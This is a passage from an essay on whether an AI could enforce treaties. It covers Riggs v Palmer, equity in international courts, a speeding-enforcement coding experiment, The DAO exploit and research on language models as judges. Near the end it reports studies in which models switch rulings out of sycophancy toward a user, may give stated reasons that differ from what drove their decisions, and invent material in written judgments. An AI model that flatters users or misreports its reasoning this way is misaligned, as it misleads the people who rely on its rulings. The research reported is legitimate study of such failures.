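An AI enforcer could give reasons and follow its own precedents, probably more consistently than Eldon did. It could not provide the other two checks, appeal and legislation, for itself, because both require someone else who can overrule it. States would also find it harder to overrule the enforcer than Parliament did to overrule Chancery. A majority in Parliament could change the law even if those who had gained from a Chancery ruling objected, but a treaty amendment generally binds only the states that accept it, and a state that has gained from the enforcer's ruling has a strong reason to refuse.

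### The murderer's inheritance

In most of the examples so far, courts used equity to protect people from the words of a rule. In Riggs v Palmer, decided in 1889, New York's highest court used it to deny someone what the words gave him. Francis Palmer, a farmer, had made a will leaving small gifts to his two daughters and almost everything else to his grandson Elmer. In 1882, after Palmer remarried and showed signs of changing the will, sixteen-year-old Elmer poisoned him. A jury convicted Elmer of murder, but he still claimed the farm under the will.

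The will was valid, and no statute barred a murderer from inheriting. In *Preston v. Palmer* (1887), the New York Supreme Court, a lower court, thought the case might prompt lawmakers to introduce such a bar but held that judges could not declare one themselves.

In the opinion published by the New York Courts, Judge Robert Earl, writing for the majority of the higher court, conceded that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. But their purpose was to carry out the final wishes of the dead, and he thought it inconceivable that the lawmakers had meant to benefit someone who killed to make a will take effect. He quoted Aristotle's definition of equity and recalled a law of Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. The judges there had not applied it to a barber who opened a patient's vein, although its words covered him. By the same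 reasoning, Elmer lost the farm even though the words of the statutes gave it to him.

Earl's second ground was the common-law maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong. He held that such maxims can control the operation of any statute or contract, and this argument did not depend on what the lawmakers intended.

Judge John Clinton Gray dissented. He said that his conscience was with the daughters but that the matter did "not lie within the domain of conscience". The legislature had listed the ways to revoke or alter a will and had forbidden all others. In 1820 a Kentucky court had upheld a will even though the man who stood to inherit had seized it to stop its maker from destroying it. Gray therefore thought it irrelevant that Palmer would probably have disinherited Elmer had he known of the plan. He objected that the majority was in effect writing a new will for a dead man, giving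 his estate to people he might not have chosen, and that it was adding to the sentence the criminal law had fixed for the murder.

French law expressly stopped murderers from inheriting, but New York's lawmakers had not copied the provision, and the two judges drew opposite conclusions from this omission. Earl inferred that the lawmakers knew of the provision and considered the common law maxim sufficient, while Gray inferred that without such a provision the courts had no power to act. Both inferences are reasonable, so a judge who looks for the lawmakers' intentions can still have discretion.

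According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, most American courts at first rejected the *Riggs* decision because they feared judicial overreach. It is now settled law in New York, where judges have extended it. New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) reports a ruling against a man who would have received his victim's estate through his wife's estate.

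For the invented treaty, Earl's method matters most where the wording doesn't help. If the treaty had defined holding as one unbroken stay in a cell, the Vienna enforcer would have had to leave the 47-hour re-arrests unpunished, but an enforcer that followed Earl could still penalize them.

Gray's point about punishment would then have more force than it had in Elmer's case. Earl replied that the court was taking nothing from Elmer, only refusing to let him acquire something by his crime. An enforcer that imposed sanctions on a state for conduct that the treaty's definition allowed could not say this, and the state could fairly object that it had followed the only rule anyone had shown it.

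Earl's test also excludes the private expectations of a government that signed without meaning to comply. He quoted an old legal digest's instruction that judges imagine the lawmaker present, ask whether he meant to cover the case, and give the answer he would have given, "being an upright and reasonable man". The government holding the dissidents might truthfully answer that it had never meant to release them. The enforcer would disregard that answer, because an upright signatory to the 48-hour rule would not have secretly planned to break it. But the enforcer would have to decide what an upright government would do with people it regards as subversives, and rival states may disagree about that.

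### Equity between states

International judges use equity more cautiously than Earl did. When Burkina Faso and Mali disputed a frontier inherited from French colonial rule, the International Court of Justice (1986) had to decide what part equity could play. It distinguished equity within the law (*infra legem*), beside it (*praeter legem*) and against it (*contra legem*).

Equity within the law is a way of interpreting existing rules. Under the 48-hour rule, it could support counting a telephone hearing as bringing a suspect "before a judge". A judge uses equity beside the law to fill a gap, for instance by awarding a prisoner compensation when the treaty has no rule on it. Equity against the law sets a clear rule aside, as an enforcer would by excusing the 70 hours. The Court accepted only equity within the law. It later used this to divide a frontier pool equally between the two countries,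 because the colonial documents did not show where the line crossed the water.

Pellet and Müller (2019), in *Article 38*, a commentary on the Court's Statute, write that a court may choose, among several possible interpretations, the one closest to justice in the circumstances, but may not rectify or revise the law. The principle of effectiveness has the same limit.

Under Article 38(2) of its Statute, the Court may decide a case *ex aequo et bono*, meaning according to what is fair and good, "if the parties agree thereto". The judges could then put aside legal rules that led to an unjust result, though Pellet and Müller think they would still have to respect the few rules from which states may never depart. When lawyers drafted the Statute of the Court's predecessor in 1920, one proposed letting judges modify a legal solution whenever justice required it. Another replied that judges should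 turn to equity only with the parties' permission, and the final text adopted his position. The predecessor court later said that such an exceptional power would need a "clear and explicit provision".

No pair of states has ever given the Court this permission. In the frontier case, both governments expressly declined to.

States may leave the clause unused for tactical reasons. Shai Dothan, in a paper whose abstract appears in International Law Observer's *Ex Aequo Et Bono*, points out that both parties have to choose fairness at the same time. Pham Quoc Hao, in a blog post also called *Ex Aequo et Bono*, argues that a state asking for fairness suggests that its legal case is weak, which may encourage its opponent to press harder. A state that expects to win on the law has no reason to agree. If so, the unused clause reveals little about states that are still negotiating a treaty and do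 not know which of them will need an exception. Some treaties made between the two world wars did provide for decisions *ex aequo et bono* where no legal rule applied.

However, an earlier episode suggests that states dislike open discretion even in advance. In 1907 they drew up a convention for an international court to hear disputes over ships captured in war. Where no recognised rule existed, its judges were to apply "the general principles of justice and equity". Too few states ratified the convention for the court to be set up, and Britain was among those that did not. Pellet and Müller attribute this mainly to uncertainty about which rules the court would apply. States were not always so reluctant to trust judges with fairness, since nineteenth-century arbitrators often behaved more like negotiators than judges. But governments usually chose those arbitrators for a single dispute, rather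 than giving a permanent body power over all their future ones.

States accept considerable discretion when they write it into a rule. The law of the sea requires neighbouring countries to divide their continental shelves so as "to achieve an equitable solution", which is hardly more precise than asking a judge to be fair. Pellet and Müller admit that equity within the law is vague enough to blur its boundary with decisions *ex aequo et bono*, though they insist on keeping the distinction. Rival powers would probably refuse to give an AI enforcer a general licence to correct their treaty, but they might agree to a rule requiring a hearing "within 48 hours, or as soon afterwards as circumstances reasonably allow". The enforcer would still have to decide whether the police should have found a boat, but every party would have agreed to let it make that judgement.

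## Rules enforced by program: a speeding experiment and The DAO

If a treaty requires a hearing "as soon as circumstances reasonably allow", a judge can decide what is reasonable after the river floods. Ordinary software can only test conditions that its programmer has written into it, so somebody has to decide beforehand. Two cases from 2013 and 2016, before language models could usefully apply written instructions, show how this changes a rule.

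### Fifty-two programs for one commute

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tried to automate enforcement of the speed limit, a law that seems to need no interpretation. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and compiled a realistic set of speed limits for it by hand. Fifty-two programmers, working separately, each wrote a program that compared the car's speed with the limits and issued mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, who had two weeks for the task.

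The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. A third group worked from a detailed specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy.

According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs all used the same data but issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Students in the letter group found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, since most officers ignore the first five or ten miles per hour over the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes the spread partly to whether programmers followed the letter of the law and punished every violation, or followed its intent and let minor ones go.

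But the letter of the law did not specify how to count offences. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, whereas the car's sensor produced a continuous stream of readings. The programmers had to decide whether to count each reading above the limit as an offence or to count a run of consecutive readings above it as one offence, and whether a longer run was a worse offence.

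In a hypothetical drive, the speed limit is 50 miles per hour and a sensor reads the car's speed every second. The car goes down a long hill at 53 for 90 seconds, slows to 50 for two seconds, and then travels at 53 for another 60 seconds.

| What the programmer decides | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 50 is an offence | 150 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 50 is an offence | 2 |
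| Runs less than ten seconds apart are one offence | 1 |
| Speeds up to 55 are not worth a ticket | 0 |

Only the last programmer departed from the wording of the limit. The other three all punish driving above 50, and a sign reading "50" gives no reason to prefer one of their totals to another. The third programmer had to decide whether a short gap ends one event and starts another, and even a strictly literal enforcer must make a similar decision about the 47-hour re-arrests.

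The fourth programmer's tolerance excuses both unavoidable and deliberate speeding. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly at it. A ticket for that would arguably be an over-inclusion, since no driver can hold a speed precisely. But a margin of five miles per hour also protects a driver who chooses to do 54 all day because he knows that nobody will stop him, which is closer to a tolerated breach. The researchers' label "intent" therefore conflates what the law is for with how much disobedience the authorities will tolerate. A purposive program would try to excuse speeding caused by hills but not deliberate speeding, which would require data on the slope of the road and the cruise control setting as well as the car's speed.

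The students had no legal training, which is a fair reason not to conclude much from their programs. However, Escher et al. (2022), in *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, asked experts in law and in computer science to build tools that advise the public on whether a statute applies to them, and preliminary results also showed considerable variation in how the experts understood and encoded the statute. As a remedy, the speeding researchers wanted a body to set standards for automated enforcement, code that outsiders could inspect, and someone with rule-making authority to make the decisions that programmers were making by default.

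Such decisions can easily go unnoticed. At the conference where Hartzog and Conti presented the experiment, the discussant, Harry Surden, gave the example of tax preparation software. Its makers have to settle many unclear points of tax law, and he thought the American tax authorities accepted their choices more or less without question.

When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, almost all of them said no. One said yes, provided she could build in a secret exception for herself. No driver could have bribed her program, but it would still have been corrupt because it would have applied her exception along with the other rules. States that want an incorruptible enforcer therefore have to worry about the people who write its instructions.

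### Laws written for imperfect enforcement

Two years later, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argued more broadly against removing slack from enforcement in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*. They argued that legislators write laws assuming, without saying so, that officials will be lenient and use discretion, so perfect enforcement gives a law an effect that its makers never considered. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post on the experiment raises the possibility that legislators even pass some strict laws hoping that the police will miss many violations. This is the domestic version of the claim that states sign treaties because they expect others to overlook breaches.

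Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis (deciding who is guilty) and action (imposing the penalty). They propose that a government that automates one of these stages should deliberately preserve some inefficiency or human judgement in the others. They accept that automation can make enforcement more consistent and reduce bias, but they think a program makes a poor judge because its programmer must make every contextual decision in advance. They also value the freedom to disobey. Henry David Thoreau could not have broken the law in protest against slavery if a machine had made lawbreaking impossible.

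The proposal treats judgement and inefficiency as partial substitutes, though they protect different people. An official who reviews each case can hear about the flood and excuse the police. A system that misses half of all violations excuses the police in only half the flood cases, and it also excuses half the governments that hold dissidents for six weeks. Rival states that wanted to soften an AI enforcer would do better to let it consider reasons than to make it miss violations at random. The argument about disobedience is also weaker between states, because a government that breaks the 48-hour rule holds someone else in a cell, whereas Thoreau went to jail himself for his own conscience.

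### An investment fund whose terms were its code

The speeding programs issued only mock tickets. Three years later, investors put money under the control of The DAO, a program that nobody was supposed to be able to overrule.

Ethereum is a network of thousands of computers that keep identical copies of a ledger. The ledger records who owns ether, the network's currency, and stores programs called *smart contracts*, which can hold ether and pay it out. Anyone can add a program. Every computer then runs it exactly as written, and it is very hard to stop or interfere with.

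The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") was an investment fund built as one of these programs. Investors sent it ether in exchange for tokens, which entitled them to vote on which projects to finance and to share in any earnings. It raised about $150 million in May 2016 (JD Supra, 2017).

The fund's promoters tied the investors' rights to the program. According to a disclaimer on the DAO Wiki, people could use the tokens only "under the terms of The DAO's smart contract code". Under the terms on the fund's website, the plain-English description of the fund was educational material that could not add to or change the terms in the code, and the code prevailed if the two disagreed.

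These terms ruled out using the description to interpret the code, the way an interpreter under the Vienna Convention uses a preamble to interpret a treaty. In one respect they went beyond literal application, because readers can argue about the ordinary meaning of a word such as "hold", whereas under these terms the code meant whatever it did when a computer ran it. A programming error could therefore never be a departure from the agreement, because it was part of it.

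### The repeated withdrawal

The error was in a feature designed to protect minorities. An investor who disagreed with the majority could "split" from the fund and take his share of the ether to a new one. The program handled a split in this order:

1. It moved the investor's share to the new fund.
2. It paid the investor any reward that he was owed.
3. It set his balance in the old fund to zero.

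An investor could act through a program, and on Ethereum a payment to a program can make it run. The payment in step 2 could therefore start a program that immediately requested another split. Because step 3 had not yet reduced the investor's balance, the fund moved the same share again. An investor with 100 ether who made the request 30 times before the fund's program reached step 3 could move 3,000 ether. Programmers call this a *re-entrancy* flaw and usually fix it by reducing the balance before paying anything out.

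On 17 June 2016 someone used the flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million and nearly a third of the fund. The ether went into a new fund with the same rules as the old one, and those rules blocked withdrawals for about four weeks. Volunteers then used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the taker's reach. Under the code, the volunteers and the taker had done the same thing, so calling one act a rescue and the other a theft required a judgement about what the split feature was for.

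### Whether the taker broke the agreement

A day after the withdrawal, an anonymous letter appeared online, supposedly from the person who had taken the ether, though nobody has confirmed who wrote it. The writer claimed to have read the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting with extra ether, and used it. The writer argued that the code contained all the terms of the agreement, so the withdrawal took only what the agreement gave, and any attempt to reverse it would be a seizure of the writer's property.

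This is a serious argument on the fund's own terms. The code was public, every investor had accepted that it took priority over the description, and the promoters could have chosen a different clause. Judge Gray, who would have let Elmer Palmer inherit, might have had some sympathy for it.

The argument is weaker if those terms were never the only law that applied. Courts do not normally let parties contract out of the rules on fraud, and a judge could have asked whether any reasonable investor thought he was agreeing to let a stranger withdraw the same share over and over. The promoters had published the purpose of splitting, so it was not a private expectation. According to JD Supra, the American securities regulator published its findings on The DAO in 2017 to show that existing securities law applied to this kind of fund-raising. Those findings did not settle who owned the ether, and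 the letter writer never took his claim to court.

### The reversal and the split

The people who ran and used Ethereum acted without waiting for a court. Developers first proposed freezing the ether, but dropped the plan when others pointed out that it would expose the network to cheap attacks. They then proposed a *hard fork*, a change to the network's rules that is incompatible with the old software. It would move the ether from The DAO and its offshoots into a new program whose only function was to refund investors.

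Supporters of the fork saw an obvious theft that they could still undo. They also worried about leaving more than 4% of all ether with the thief, because the developers planned to eventually give large holders a role in running the network.

Opponents replied that people used Ethereum because its programs ran as written and nobody could interfere. If a majority could move the taker's ether, it could move anyone's, and governments would soon ask for similar interventions. They added that Ethereum itself had not malfunctioned, since the error was in one fund's program and the investors had accepted that risk. Many suspected that The DAO was being rescued because it was large and had well-connected investors, and that the victims of a smaller error would get nothing. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because the supporters had no general rule for deciding which errors deserved a reversal.

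Ether holders voted informally in mid-July, with each vote weighted by the amount of ether the voter held. About 87% of the vote was in favour of the fork, but voters held only about 4.5 million of the 82 million ether in existence, a turnout of some 5.5%. Around a quarter of the votes in favour came from a single account. Those who voted for the fork therefore held less than 5% of all ether, and it is impossible to tell whether those who didn't vote approved, objected or had not heard about the vote.

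Besides the vote, the fork needed the people operating the network's computers to install the new software. On 20 July 2016 most of them did. The record of the original withdrawal remained on the ledger, but the ether went to the refund program and investors could claim it back.

A minority kept running the old software. On their version of the ledger, which became known as Ethereum Classic, the taker still had his ether. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both ledgers, and within days people were trading the two as separate currencies.

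### Specification and override

In both cases, the software enforced rules literally because of what people had written, not because it was incorruptible. The students who coded the intent of the speed limit had different instructions from those who coded its letter, but their programs were no easier to bribe. The DAO paid out repeatedly because its programmers put two steps in the wrong order, and its promoters had adopted terms that gave this mistake priority over the stated purpose. Both cases are poor evidence about an enforcer that can read a preamble, because none of these programs could.

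The DAO is better evidence about overrides. People restored the fund's purpose after the program had defeated it, but in unusually favourable circumstances. The four-week delay gave them time to act, the ether was still on a ledger they controlled, and a payment is easy to reverse. If an AI enforcer had answered a supposed breach with military force, people could undo much less of the damage.

Ethereum's users could also disagree without either side having to give way, because a ledger can be copied. If states disagreed about whether to override a ruling on the six-week detentions, one side would have to give way, because the prisoners could not be both held and released.

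## Experiments on language models that apply rules

Language models learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Unlike the speeding programs, they can take in a rule together with the reason for it. Researchers can therefore describe a case, ask a model whether someone broke a rule, and see how far the answer depends on the rule's words and how far on its purpose. If machines naturally tended to apply rules literally, these experiments should show it.

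### A guide dog and a parrot

Suppose a restaurant bans dogs in order to stop pets from disturbing its customers. Four kinds of visitor can then arrive:

| | Breaks the words | Keeps to the words |
|---|---|---|
| Defeats the purpose | A woman with a noisy dog | A woman with a squawking parrot |
| Respects the purpose | A blind man with a well-trained guide dog | A man having lunch with a friend |

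The guide dog is an over-inclusion and the parrot is a loophole.

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested people and 13 language models on cases like these. Besides the ban on dogs, the cases involved bans on shoes indoors, shooting wild animals, and vehicles in a park (a stock example in legal philosophy). In the main experiment, participants rated how far they agreed that the person "broke the rule" on a seven-point scale.

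Earlier experiments used cases that were already online, so a model might have memorised people's answers. The researchers therefore wrote a second, matching set. The parrot case comes from this set; its counterpart in the older set has a monkey. They gave both sets to four models whose training data ended before the new cases existed: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2. They ran each model 240 times and collected answers from 115 people, each of whom saw only one set.

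Both the words and the purpose affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. On the new cases, breaking the words raised a model's rating by 2.6 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, and defeating the purpose raised it by 2.4 to 3.2. People also gave the words slightly less weight in the new cases than in the old ones, which the researchers had not planned, and all four models shifted in the same direction. It's hard to see how a model could have memorised this difference, since nobody had yet observed it.

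A second round used four newer and mostly cheaper models, of the kind that courts might run in large numbers. The researchers also varied the instructions and reversed the scale, so that 7 meant strong disagreement. These changes moved the ratings somewhat, but in every model the rule's words and its purpose both still mattered. The words had the larger effect, estimated at 1.75 to 2.72 across the set-ups, compared with 0.8 to 1.19 for the purpose, so these models would tend to judge the guide dog's owner more harshly than the parrot's.

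People also gave a rule's words more weight than its purpose in an earlier experiment whose results the study reuses. The gap was wider when they had to wait 15 seconds before answering than when they had to answer within four. One explanation is that the delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction.

To compare the newer models with people, Nunes and colleagues averaged the ratings for each case and calculated the correlation between each model's averages and people's, which measures how closely they rose and fell together. The median correlation was about 0.91 and the lowest, for GPT-5 Mini, was 0.78, out of a maximum of 1. So the models' ratings mostly matched people's on which cases were worse, but not necessarily on how bad they were. A model that rated every case one point higher than people did would still have a correlation of 1.

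The models also differed considerably from one another. In a version with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus applied rules almost literally. It found a violation in 89% to 98% of the cases that broke only the rule's words, depending on whether the prompt mentioned a short time limit or a delay, and in only 18% to 24% of those that defeated only its purpose. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 54% to 70% and 46% to 49%, so the stated purpose affected its answers far more than it affected Claude's.

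The last round tested whether more thinking makes a difference, using five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, that have a setting for how much they think before answering. Three showed no detectable change between low, medium and high effort. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of the words fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort. GPT-OSS, a model that anyone can download, found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low. The study describes both models as moving towards purpose. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a machine becomes more literal the harder it thinks, because only two of the five models changed and there were 60 runs at each setting.

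### A war crimes appeal

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a simulated appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The appeal was based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the description of the defendant made him sympathetic and whether precedent (earlier decisions on the same question) supported the lower court's ruling. The defendant's character influenced the judges much more than precedent did.

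In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved much the same way. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a *formalist*, meaning that it decided only by legal rules and precedents.

They then tried to change this behavior by asking GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to take sympathy into account. According to Tech.co's *Study*, they also introduced it to legal realism, the theory that judges decide partly on grounds outside the law, and urged it to think about justice more broadly. None of these attempts worked. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

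A blog post about the experiment, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), suggests that the model's formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture". (Another language model, Claude, drafted the post, and the two researchers lightly edited it.) A failure of prompting can't show that the architecture is responsible, because developers shape a model's behaviour mainly by training it, and the same architecture might behave differently after different training.

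Posner and Saran's follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, found similar behaviour in a newer model, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* It compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case in which a driver had injured a friend in an accident while giving him a lift. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a fixed rule or a more open standard. Unlike the judges, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described an experiment about which jurisdiction's law applied. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes.

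Posner doubts that this makes the models good judges, since law students also apply the law rigidly and few people would want students on the bench. Rival states might disagree, because although a judge's sympathy for a defendant can be humane, sympathy for one party to a treaty looks much like bias to the others.

### Sympathy, purpose and instructions

The restaurant cases and the war crimes appeal test different things, so their results can differ without conflicting. A defendant's likeability is irrelevant to the purpose of the law on war crimes, so a judge who follows the law's purpose should ignore it, just as a judge who follows its letter should. Under the 48-hour rule, a police chief might ask for leniency because he is devoted to his elderly mother, or because the courthouse is flooded. Only the flood bears on the rule's purpose. GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that it would ignore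 the chief's devotion to his mother, but the experiment did not include anything like the flood. That would have required a precedent whose words covered the defendant's case but whose reasons did not.

The tasks also differed. The restaurant task was to decide whether someone had broken a rule, and it left open what counts as breaking it. In the appeal, the model acted as a judge reviewing a legal decision. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that such framing strongly affects models' decisions. They collected about 50,000 decisions in six experiments and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just, whereas people balanced the two.

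Katz and Zamir had slightly more success with prompting than Posner and Saran. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people. Requiring the models to give reasons made little difference.

This is a problem for anyone who wants an enforcer to follow the Vienna Convention, which requires it to consider the words and the purpose together. A model that treats its instructions as a choice between law and justice might be too literal under one wording of them and too free under another. The models did combine words and purpose in a single judgement in the restaurant cases, which is more encouraging, but some models may have given purpose too much weight. The word "dog" cannot cover a parrot, so an interpreter that treats the text as a limit would have to find no violation by the parrot's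 owner, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro found one in nearly half the cases of that kind. A next experiment could give models the text of Article 31 and test whether they close the loopholes that the words allow them to close and leave the others open.

Language models may also be susceptible to sympathy. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models for the virtuous victim effect, a tendency to think better of someone's character because another person has wronged them. The effect was larger in the models than in people, though the models were much less impressed by a person's credentials. A state that could present itself as the victim might benefit from this effect, although a model that thinks well of a victim won't necessarily rule in the victim's favour.

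### Consistent with itself

Most of these studies found that models' answers vary less than people's. In the restaurant experiment, Nunes and colleagues set each model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its answers, to the value that best reproduced the spread of human opinion. The answers from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o still had only about half the human spread. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentencing by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with sentencing by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences differed much less than the judges' did.

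This consistency is reassuring only once the parties have agreed on which model to use. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave more than 158,000 answers to the classic question of whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if he can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version of the test, two of the models were each highly consistent but gave nearly opposite advice. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it only 3.9% of the time.

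A single machine would not vary as Selden's Chancellors did, but states would first have to agree on which machine to use, and a government that expected to need flexibility would have good reason to prefer a different model from the one its neighbours prefer. The models might differ less when judging a party than when advising one, but the difference between them is too large for the parties to leave the choice to a technical committee.

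### Better advocates

An enforcer that nobody can bribe might still be swayed by argument. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much an advocate's skill affects a model acting as a judge. They chose 15 hard cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the appeal judges. Four language models of differing ability wrote a total of 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty judging set-ups, which varied in model size and amount of reasoning, then read one argument from each side and decided who should win.

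The researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so over many trials each had the better case about equally often. If the quality of the argument made no difference, each should have won about half the time. The measure of persuadability is the distance from that half. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials against each other, it is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

An advocate who wins 75 of 100 trials gives a value of 0.25, and one who wins all 100 gives the maximum of 0.5.

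Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairings of advocates, the stronger one won on average between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Part of this influence is legitimate. A judge ought to respond to a good legal point that the other side has missed, and some evidence suggests the models did. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments lawyers had used in the real case, it beat a version of itself without those arguments in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Human courts may be no better, since clients pay for expensive lawyers in the hope of winning.

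The effect of the order in which a judge reads the arguments is harder to defend. The researchers repeated the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates with the two sides reversed. This changed the winner in 11% of trials for the steadiest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58% for the least steady, a small version of GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning. The small model had looked like the least persuadable judge in the main experiment. It seems to have resisted the better advocate because it could not tell which one was better, and its decisions were close to random. States that tested a candidate enforcer only for resistance to clever arguments might therefore pick one that did not understand them.

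In another test, the judges decided a case without hearing any argument, then received an unanswered argument for the opposite result. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their decisions in fewer than a fifth of the trials, while several small models changed theirs in more than four-fifths. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger allowance for reasoning, switched in 11% of trials when it saw only the argument, but in 55% when the prompt also included its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. When each side has an advocate, the model has no single user to agree with.

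This suggests that a treaty's enforcer should never hear one party alone, particularly after a ruling, when the losing government would be most eager to talk to it. Even with both sides present, a state with a stronger AI advocate would have an advantage that its rivals might not detect, because each ruling would come with a respectable argument. The advantage would presumably be greatest where the agreed standards leave the enforcer discretion, as in whether the flooded police should have found a boat. The government that holds dissidents for six weeks has a much weaker case than any litigant in the experiment. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose questions on which good judges disagree, and did not test whether a brilliant advocate could win a hopeless case.

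### From restaurant signs to treaties

All of this evidence comes from settings that differ from treaty enforcement. The restaurant cases are a few sentences long, and the purpose of each rule is simple, plainly stated, and undisputed. Treaties often have several conflicting purposes, and states may choose a vague preamble because they could not agree on a purpose. Most of the rules and cases also come from domestic life and domestic courts. Even the war crimes appeal concerned one man's guilt rather than a government's conduct.

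Nobody in these experiments tried to deceive the model about the facts, either. The judges in the persuasion study received a fixed summary of each case, whereas a government accused of re-arresting prisoners at the gate would deny it or produce paperwork showing 30 unrelated arrests. The models' judgments also had no consequences for anyone. A person who agrees that the blind man "broke the rule" may still think it absurd to throw him out, so we cannot tell from a model's rating what it would do if it had the power to impose sanctions.

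Writing a reasoned judgment is also harder than choosing an answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam that qualifies people to decide Polish disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions about the law, but none passed the part that required a written judgment. Their weaknesses included invented material, wrong citations and poor argument. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the result is weak evidence of what models can do now.

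Doubts about whether models' stated reasons are their real ones may last longer. Posner said in his lecture that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments, but that these may not be what drives their decisions. Nunes and colleagues found something similar in a small sample of the reasoning that models wrote before answering. It tended to be about the rule's wording, even in cases where only the purpose had been defeated, and seldom mentioned the purpose, although the purpose clearly affected the models' ratings. Lawyers came to predict Chancery's rulings from its reasons, but states could not do the same with an enforcer whose published reasons cited only the text while its decisions also depended on purpose. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) raises the related objection that producing the words of a judgment is not enough for legitimate legal interpretation, and that supporters of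 AI judges have yet to explain what more is needed.

These results don't show how a superintelligent enforcer would apply rules, since it would be trained differently and might not resemble a language model. But Nunes and colleagues found 13 models that give weight to purpose, and even one is enough to refute the claim that any machine must apply rules literally. How much weight a future system gave to purpose would depend on how its developers trained and instructed it. The gap between Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests that developers can arrive at very different answers without deliberately choosing one.

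## The European Court of Human Rights: evolving meaning and room for national choice

Among existing institutions, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg probably comes closest to an enforcer that applies agreed values by their purpose. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty first signed in 1950 that now binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. Individuals can bring cases against their own governments, and a state that loses has a legal duty to comply, but the Court cannot force it to. The Committee of Ministers, on which the member governments sit, supervises compliance.

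The Court's doctrine of *evolving interpretation* allows a state's duties to grow beyond anything the signatories foresaw. Its *margin of appreciation* has an opposing effect, because it leaves each state a range of acceptable ways to respect a right.

### A right that nobody had written down

In October 1969 a violent disturbance broke out at Parkhurst prison on the Isle of Wight. An injured officer said he thought Sidney Golder, who was serving fifteen years for robbery, had been among his attackers. Another officer said Golder had been with him in the television room, and the prison never brought charges. Golder suspected that the accusation was keeping him from getting parole, so he asked to consult a solicitor about suing the first officer for libel. The Home Secretary refused.

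Article 6(1) of the Convention entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, when their civil rights are being decided. It describes what a trial must be like but does not mention a right to start one. In *Case of Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975), the European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found that right in the article, by nine votes to three. The majority reasoned that if the article covered only trials already under way, a government could abolish its courts without breaching it. The judges followed the Vienna Convention's rule of interpretation, which both sides accepted, and drew on the reference to the rule of law in the European Convention's preamble. They denied that they were "forcing new obligations" on the states.

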